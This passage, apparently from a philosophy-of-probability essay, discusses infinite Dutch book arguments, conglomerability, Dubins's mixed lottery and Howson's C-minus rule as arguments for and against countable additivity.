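The original sale asks the lottery bettor to give bets away for nothing, and a natural objection is that nobody has to accept a bet that can only lose. Easwaran shows that the sale still works if people accept only strictly favourable bets, as Skyrms suggested. Suppose the bookmaker pays a bonus of 1/3 of a dollar for a $1 bet on ticket 1, 1/9 for ticket 2, 1/27 for ticket 3 and so on. A bettor who gives each ticket probability zero should welcome every offer. But the bonuses total only 50 cents, and the bettor must pay out a dollar whichever ticket wins.

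The change also removes the worry that Williamson's argument proves too much. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land on any point of a line. Each point has probability zero, so a bookmaker who wants a bet on every point must pay a bonus for each. If the bonuses total no more than a dollar, at most 100 can be a cent or more, at most 1,000 can be a tenth of a cent or more, and so on. Every positive bonus appears in one of these finite lists, so the bookmaker can pay for only as many points as there are positive integers. The line has more points than that, and the dart can land on one the bookmaker has not paid for. Easwaran's version therefore rules out the fair lottery over the integers but allows the uniform distribution on a line.

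Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, see no reason why a person should have to accept infinitely many favourable bets but not infinitely many fair ones. If a person must also accept infinitely many fair bets, the argument rules out the uniform distribution on the line as well as the lottery. The two kinds of bet do differ when offered singly, since a person prefers a favourable bet to nothing but is indifferent to a fair one. But this difference does not explain why favourable bets must stay favourable when there are infinitely many of them, which Howson disputes.

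Their second objection uses called-off bets, which the bookmaker cancels and refunds unless some condition holds. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate these with a dart that lands at random on a square board, a third of which is covered by a vertical strip R. Each vertical line inside R can be paired with a different point outside R, with no point left over, because there are as many lines in the strip as points outside it. If Gretel learns that the dart hit either a particular line or the point paired with it, she may well give probability 2/3 to the line.

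She then has reason to accept a bet that costs her $3 if the dart is in R and pays her $2 if it is not, because the dart is probably outside R. For each pair, she also has reason to accept a bet that pays her $2 if the dart is in R and costs her $3 if it is not, and that is called off unless the dart hit that pair. Exactly one of these conditional bets stands. If the dart is in R, she loses $3 on the first bet and wins $2 on the conditional one, and if it is outside R, she wins $2 on the first and loses $3 on the conditional one. Either way she loses $1 overall, although every bet was strictly favourable and her probabilities for where the dart lands are countably additive.

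Easwaran's bonuses cannot protect Gretel, because the bookmaker owes nothing on a bet that has been called off. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a theorem that extends the result to every countably additive distribution that breaks the additivity rule for some larger infinity, as the uniform distribution on the line does. The cause is a mismatch between conditional and unconditional probabilities, known as a failure of conglomerability. Easwaran could reply that Gretel should not have probabilities conditional on a single line, which has probability zero. In later work he prefers Kolmogorov's treatment of such cases. Seidenfeld and colleagues answer that this treatment presupposes countable additivity, so Easwaran cannot use it to establish countable additivity.

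Bartha's bettor also has reason to accept Easwaran's sale, even though they have no price for a ticket to which a bookmaker could add a bonus. Suppose a bookmaker offers them 25 cents for a $1 bet on ticket 1. If they sell, they can spread the risk over the first eight tickets with seven relative bets, each between ticket 1 and a different one of the other seven. Each bet pays them 12.5 cents if ticket 1 wins and costs them 12.5 cents if the other ticket wins. They then owe 12.5 cents if any of the eight tickets wins and nothing otherwise. Since they received 25 cents for the sale, they are sure to make at least 12.5 cents.

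By the same reasoning, Bartha's bettor should sell ticket 2 for 12.5 cents, with the risk spread over 16 tickets, and ticket n for 1/2^(n+1) dollars. Together the sales bring in 50 cents and cost a dollar. The bettor can avoid this loss only by refusing the full collection while approving of each sale. But if that is allowed, the bettor doesn't need to give up ticket prices, because someone who prices every ticket at zero can avoid a loss in the same way.

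Bartha also mentions the option of making the probabilities infinitesimal, but this does not prevent the sale either. In a story by Arntzenius and colleagues, the angel Gabriel thinks God is equally likely to choose any of infinitely many planets. He gives each planet an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Satan offers him a bet on each planet n, in which Gabriel pays $2 if God chooses it and otherwise receives 1/2^n dollars. Gabriel finds each bet favorable, but if he takes them all, he pays $2 and receives less than $1.

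### Packages that converge

In a preprint from May 2026, Lopez-Wild argues that Pettigrew gave up on infinite Dutch books too soon. In McGee's example, the first ten bets are together worth $10 on average and the first hundred are worth $100, yet the whole collection is worth −$1. The averages for the finite parts do not approach the average for the whole. Lopez-Wild proposes to admit only packages whose averages do, which he says "converge in mean". With this restriction, he argues, a Dutch book exists against anyone who violates countable additivity and nobody else.

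The proposal builds on a theorem from lecture notes that the statistician David Freedman wrote in 2003. Freedman allows an infinite package of bets if the running total of gains or losses never exceeds some fixed sum of money, regardless of how many bets are counted or how they turn out. He shows that anyone who must accept such packages is open to a Dutch book unless their probabilities are countably additive. McGee's bets break this limit because their payoffs grow without limit. The bets that Stern and Kadane reorder to exploit a believer in the coin-toss lottery also break it.

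Lopez-Wild uses the dominated convergence theorem to treat packages that meet Freedman's condition as a special case of those that converge in mean. But that theorem assumes countable additivity, and the lottery shows why this matters. By the bettor's own probabilities, giving away bets on the first ten tickets has an expected value of zero, and so does giving away bets on the first million. Giving away a bet on every ticket loses a dollar for certain, so its expected value is −$1. Since the expected value stays at zero for any finite number of tickets and never approaches −$1, the full package does not converge in mean for this bettor, and Lopez-Wild's rule excludes it.

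Strictly favourable bets also cannot produce a sure loss if the expected value of the running total must converge to that of the whole package. Whatever the bettor's probabilities, the expected value of the running total rises with each favourable bet, so it cannot approach the expected value of a package that loses in every case. Merely fair bets can produce a sure loss that meets this condition. Suppose the lottery bettor agrees, for nothing in return, to pay 50 cents if ticket 1 wins, 25 cents if ticket 2 wins, and so on. They lose something whichever ticket wins, but their expected loss is smaller than any positive amount. However, Lopez-Wild's argument relies on bets that a person is required to accept, and nobody is required to accept a merely fair bet.

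One could instead calculate the expected values with countably additive probabilities, and the series for the original sale would then converge. But the bettor would be right to ask why someone else's probabilities should decide which bets they must accept.

Freedman's condition avoids this problem because it concerns only money. The lottery sale meets the condition, since nobody ever loses more than a dollar on it. But the condition only separates packages with a limit on gains and losses from those without one. A further premise, a form of extended (A), is needed to conclude that a bettor who would accept every finite part of the sale must therefore accept the whole.

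Lopez-Wild defends his restriction on practical grounds, since real gamblers have only so much money to lose. But they also make only finitely many bets. He also argues that a sure loss counts against a person's beliefs only if it is avoidable, and that adopting countably additive beliefs avoids it. The lottery bettor could instead avoid the loss by keeping their beliefs and declining the full set of bets.

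## The paradox that made Howson give up the fair lottery

The difficulty that Dubins raised with his mixed lottery does not depend on betting. Because a fair coin chooses between the two lotteries, a person believes to degree 1/2 before the draw that the winning number will come from the fair one. Suppose ticket 7 wins. The fair lottery gives this ticket probability 0 and the coin-toss lottery gives it 1/128. By Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence,

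P(fair lottery, given 7) = (1/2 × 0) / (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/128) = 0.

The answer is the same for every other number. If ticket 7,000,000 wins, that is still evidence for the coin-toss lottery, even though it would have needed 6,999,999 tails in a row. This is because the coin-toss lottery gave that ticket a tiny positive probability, while the fair lottery gave it probability zero.

So the person is undecided between the two lotteries, yet knows that any result will make them certain it came from the coin-toss lottery. De Finetti thought such surprises "are called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". Howson came to regard that answer as disingenuous.

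### Conglomerability

Suppose a doctor knows that every possible result of a scan would leave her between 70% and 80% sure that a patient has a disease. It would be strange for her to be only 20% sure before the scan. Conglomerability rules this out by requiring that if the probability of an event lies between two bounds given every cell of a partition (a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true), then its unconditional probability lies between them too. In Dubins's example, the probability of the fair lottery is 0 given each number that could be drawn. Conglomerability therefore requires it to be 0 before the draw, but it is 1/2.

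Countably additive probabilities never fail in this way when the partition is countable, because the unconditional probability is then an average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probability of each cell. If every conditional probability is zero, the unconditional probability is zero too. In the mixed lottery the weights add up to only 1/2, so the average leaves out the half of the probability that comes from the fair lottery.

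The problem extends beyond Dubins's example. Howson cites a 1984 theorem by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. Under fairly general conditions, every merely finitely additive probability function that takes infinitely many values violates conglomerability in some countable partition.

Seidenfeld and Schervish had argued in 1983 that such beliefs are inconsistent because they lead to a sure loss. Stewart and Nielsen restate the argument in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle* (2021). In Dubins's example, the person buys a $1 bet on the fair lottery for 50 cents. For each number, they also give away a $1 bet on the fair lottery that the bookmaker cancels unless that number wins. If the fair lottery supplies the number, the person collects a dollar on the first bet and owes a dollar on the one bet that still stands. If the coin-toss lottery supplies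 it, neither bet pays, so they lose the 50 cents either way.

Howson maintained in 2008 that this argument needs an infinite sum, even though only two bets are in force once the number is known. He said that denying this confuses a gamble with its payoff. The loss comes from two bets, but the person had to accept infinitely many before the draw, and only extended (A) makes that whole collection fair. This is a good answer to the bookmaker, but it doesn't resolve the original puzzle, because the person can foresee their change of mind without making any bets.

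### Can every ticket be better off?

Easwaran also argues for countable additivity without appealing to betting. Under his Comparative Principle, which he adapts from the philosopher Alexander Pruss, no lottery can make every ticket more likely to win than it is in another lottery with the same tickets. The coin-toss lottery and the fair lottery would break this rule, because every ticket has a positive probability of winning the coin-toss lottery and probability 0 of winning the fair one. Everybody with a ticket in the fair lottery would want to swap it for the same ticket in the coin-toss lottery, although each lottery has exactly one winner. Easwaran thinks this absurd, and he rejects the fair lottery because nobody disputes the coin-toss one.

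The argument applies whenever the probabilities of the tickets add up to less than 1. Adding half of the shortfall to the probability of ticket 1, a quarter to that of ticket 2 and so on makes every ticket more probable. If the probabilities already add up to 1, there is no shortfall to distribute. The principle also doesn't rule out the uniform distribution on a line, because no distribution can give every point a positive probability.

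A defender of the fair lottery can point out that the holders of tickets above 10 do better in it as a group. One of them wins with probability 1, compared with 1/1,024 in the coin-toss lottery. Easwaran thinks this counts further against the fair lottery, because each of those holders does worse individually. His principle is appealing because we think of tickets as sharing a fixed amount of probability, so one can gain only if another loses. For an infinite lottery, however, that assumption is very close to countable additivity, and de Finetti would not grant it.

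Stewart and Nielsen doubt that the Comparative Principle will persuade anyone who has already accepted failures of conglomerability. They prove that the principle is strictly stronger than conglomerability in any single partition whose cells all have positive probability. Their example replaces Dubins's fair lottery with one that gives ticket 1 no chance, ticket 2 a chance of 1/12, ticket 3 a chance of 3/40 and so on, always less than in the coin-toss lottery. Learning the winning number then raises the probability of the coin-toss lottery from 1/2 to 1 if the number is 1, to 3/4 if it is 2, to 5/8 if it is 3, and by less and less after that. These values come arbitrarily close to 1/2, so conglomerability holds in this partition. But the probabilities of the tickets still add up to less than 1, so the Comparative Principle fails.

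Seidenfeld and colleagues object that for some collections of events, no probabilities satisfy the principle. Their example is elementary logic, where each sentence combines finitely many basic statements with "and", "or" and "not". For a fair coin, the basic statements could be "toss 1 lands heads", "toss 2 lands heads" and so on. If we divide the tosses into blocks of 10, 20, 30 and so on, we can form the sentences "block 1 is all heads", "block 2 is the first block that is all heads", "block 3 is the first block that is all heads" and so on.

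No two of these sentences can be true together. They also count as exhaustive in this language, because no consistent sentence in it rules them all out. A sentence mentions only finitely many tosses, so unless it is a contradiction, it allows some later block to be all heads. The Comparative Principle therefore requires the probabilities of these sentences to add up to 1, but they add up to less than 1/1,000. The conflict remains if the tosses are given other probabilities, because one can replace "all heads" in each block with whichever sequence is least likely.

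This result depends on the ban on infinitely long sentences. Without it, "no block is ever all heads" would also be a sentence, and it would have the missing probability. So the objection is strong against anyone who says that all consistent beliefs must satisfy the principle, whatever language they are expressed in, but weaker against those who want the principle only for standard probability theory, which allows infinite combinations of events.

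A different difficulty arises when a person has a probability for every set of points on a line. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that, given an assumption about how many points a line has, countable additivity then forces all the probability onto a countable set of points. That excludes the uniform distribution, which Easwaran wanted to keep. Standard probability theory avoids this result by leaving some sets of points without a probability.

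### Giving up the rule for learning

In 2008 Howson treated Dubins's example much as de Finetti had, as odd but consistent. By 2014 he had decided that he had to give something up because of it, and he chose to give up conditionalisation as a general rule. Under this rule, someone who learns that 7 won should adopt their old probabilities given 7 as their new probabilities.

His argument used the Reflection Principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Roughly, if a person knows that a sound method will lead them to believe something to degree p, they should already believe it to degree p. In Dubins's example, the person knows that conditionalising will make them certain that the coin-toss lottery was chosen. If conditionalising were sound here, they would have to be certain of this before the draw. That would be absurd, because a fair coin chooses the lottery. Howson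 concluded that conditionalising is not sound in this case.

De Finetti had already described a way of betting that ignores the conditional probabilities. The bettor picks a threshold, say 10, and bets on the coin-toss lottery if the winning number is 10 or lower and on the fair lottery if it is higher. The coin-toss lottery produces a number above 10 with probability 1/1,024, and the fair lottery does so with probability 1. Before the draw, the bettor therefore has a probability of 2,047/2,048 of choosing the right lottery. Someone who conditionalises always bets on the coin-toss lottery and has only an even chance of being right.

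This seems to favour the 2014 view, but it gives the person no new rule to follow. A threshold of 11 does better than 10, 12 does better than 11, and so on, so no threshold is best. The method also doesn't settle how confident the person should be in the fair lottery after seeing a particular number.

Pruss had used Dubins's example to argue against infinitesimal probabilities. In *Repelling a Prussian Charge with a Solution to a Paradox of Dubins*, Howson (2018) replied that the argument relies on conditionalising, which he still held to be "self-defeating" in such examples. He changed his mind in *Beyond finite additivity*, submitted in August 2019. *In Memoriam* (Urbach 2024) reports that this was his final paper and that he died the following January.

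In that paper, Howson calls his earlier solution "a strategy of despair". On the Bayesian view he had defended for decades, people learn from experience by conditionalising, so giving that up comes close to giving up the view. He now thought it better to give up the fair lottery.

### The C-minus rule

Howson needed a reason to reject the lottery besides the paradox itself. He found it in the old idea that certainty passes from the premises of a valid argument to its conclusion. Finite additivity guarantees this for finitely many premises, because if each has probability 1, so does their conjunction and anything that follows from it. In standard logic the guarantee extends to infinitely many premises, because whatever follows from them follows from finitely many of them.

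It fails once statements can be infinitely long. In the fair lottery, "ticket 1 loses" has probability 1, and so does "ticket 2 loses", and so on. Together these statements imply that every ticket loses, which has probability 0. To prevent this, Howson proposes a rule called C-minus: if each of countably many statements has probability 1, so does their conjunction. The name is short for "continuity minus" because the rule weakens Kolmogorov's continuity axiom, which is equivalent to countable additivity given the other axioms.

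The rule excludes the fair lottery immediately, because some ticket must win. It also excludes Dubins's combination of probabilities:

1. For each number n, the probability that n wins and comes from the fair lottery is 0. So "if n wins, it does not come from the fair lottery" has probability 1.
2. By the C-minus rule, all these statements are true together with probability 1.
3. Some number is certain to win, so with probability 1 the winning number does not come from the fair lottery.

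But the person gave the fair lottery probability 1/2. The proof uses no bets and does not assume that the person will conditionalise. More generally, the rule excludes every case where an event has probability 0 given each cell of a countable partition but positive probability overall.

Howson still treats probability as a kind of logic, but the comparison now counts against the fair lottery. In 2008 he cited standard logic, which is compact. His last paper relies instead on an infinitary logic, in which "and" and "or" can join a countably infinite number of sentences and an infinite conjunction follows from all its parts together.

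He gives several reasons for the change. Logicians have studied such systems since the 1950s, and Dana Scott, who proved some of the main results, considered this one the proper extension of standard logic to infinitely long formulas. Probability theorists have also used infinite combinations of events for over a century. The strong law of large numbers concerns such a combination, and so does the claim that some ticket in the lottery will win. Someone who defends the lottery therefore already uses such statements, and Howson finds it arbitrary to allow them in arguments but deny that being certain of the premises makes one certain of the conclusion.

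A difficulty is that Howson cannot treat every conclusion that follows from infinitely many certain premises as certain. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a line, then for each point, "the dart misses this point" has probability 1. Together, these statements imply that the dart misses the whole line, which has probability 0. If the C-minus rule covered uncountably many statements, it would rule out continuous distributions and with them most of probability theory.

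Howson replies that nobody measures an exact point. A measurement places the dart within some interval, and one can divide a line into at most countably many intervals of positive length. This distinguishes the dart from the lottery, since a person can read the number on a ticket exactly. But the distinction rests on a fact about measurement, and the principle was supposed to come from logic. If deduction as such preserves certainty, the number of premises should not matter. De Finetti's supporters can object, much as they usually do to countable additivity, that Howson stops at countable conjunctions because mathematicians need him to.

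### How much the rule still permits

The C-minus rule is much weaker than countable additivity. It is also easier to satisfy in the elementary language that caused trouble for the Comparative Principle. With a fair coin, every consistent sentence in that language has positive probability, so only logical truths have probability 1, and the rule holds automatically.

The same reasoning gives a lottery that obeys the C-minus rule but violates countable additivity. Suppose a person has opinions only about the winning number. The probability they give each set of tickets is the average of its probabilities in the coin-toss lottery and in a fair lottery over the even tickets alone. Every ticket then has a positive probability, so a statement about the winning number can have probability 1 only if it is true whichever ticket wins. Any conjunction of such statements is also true whichever ticket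 wins, so the C-minus rule holds.

The coin-toss lottery produces an even number with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. The lottery over the even tickets always produces an even number. The person's probability for "even" is therefore the average of 1/3 and 1, or 2/3. If they learn that the winner is ticket 1 or ticket 2, which had probabilities 1/4 and 1/8, their probability for "even" falls to 1/3. The same happens with tickets 3 and 4, and with every later pair. The person therefore thinks an even number is twice as likely as an odd one, but knows that learning which pair contains the winner will reverse those odds.

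The reversal becomes more extreme if we replace the coin-toss lottery with a countably additive one that favours the odd ticket by 99 to 1 in every pair, and give it a weight of 1% in the average. The person is then more than 99% sure that the winning number is even, and knows that learning which pair contains it will make them 99% sure that it is odd. The C-minus rule also permits these beliefs.

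The rule excludes these probabilities if the person also thinks that the number comes from one of the two lotteries. For every ticket, the statement that the fair lottery does not produce it would then have probability 1, although the fair lottery has a positive probability of being the source. The rule also excludes Dubins's mixed lottery in this case, but the mixed lottery passes the test if the person has no opinion about where the number comes from. It seems odd that consistency should depend on this opinion, since the person's probabilities for the tickets are the same either way.

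Howson did not think that violating conglomerability was enough to make beliefs inconsistent, although a foreseen change from 99% to 1% looks hardly better than Dubins's example, which he had called very nearly a contradiction. Mathematicians have accepted other counterintuitive results when the theory that came with them was valuable enough, and even countably additive probabilities can violate conglomerability when the partition is uncountable. He objected to Dubins's example because it broke an independent principle about certainty, which the lottery that favours even tickets does not break.

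Howson was therefore confident about the C-minus rule but left countable additivity open. He thought that citing theorems about opinions converging on the truth would beg the question, as Kelly's example of Sextus suggests. He gave more weight to physics, where scientists use the axiom almost without question because their most successful models depend on it. He recommended that philosophers who adopt it too be as cautious as Kolmogorov, who said only that it had "been found expedient in researches of the most diverse sort".
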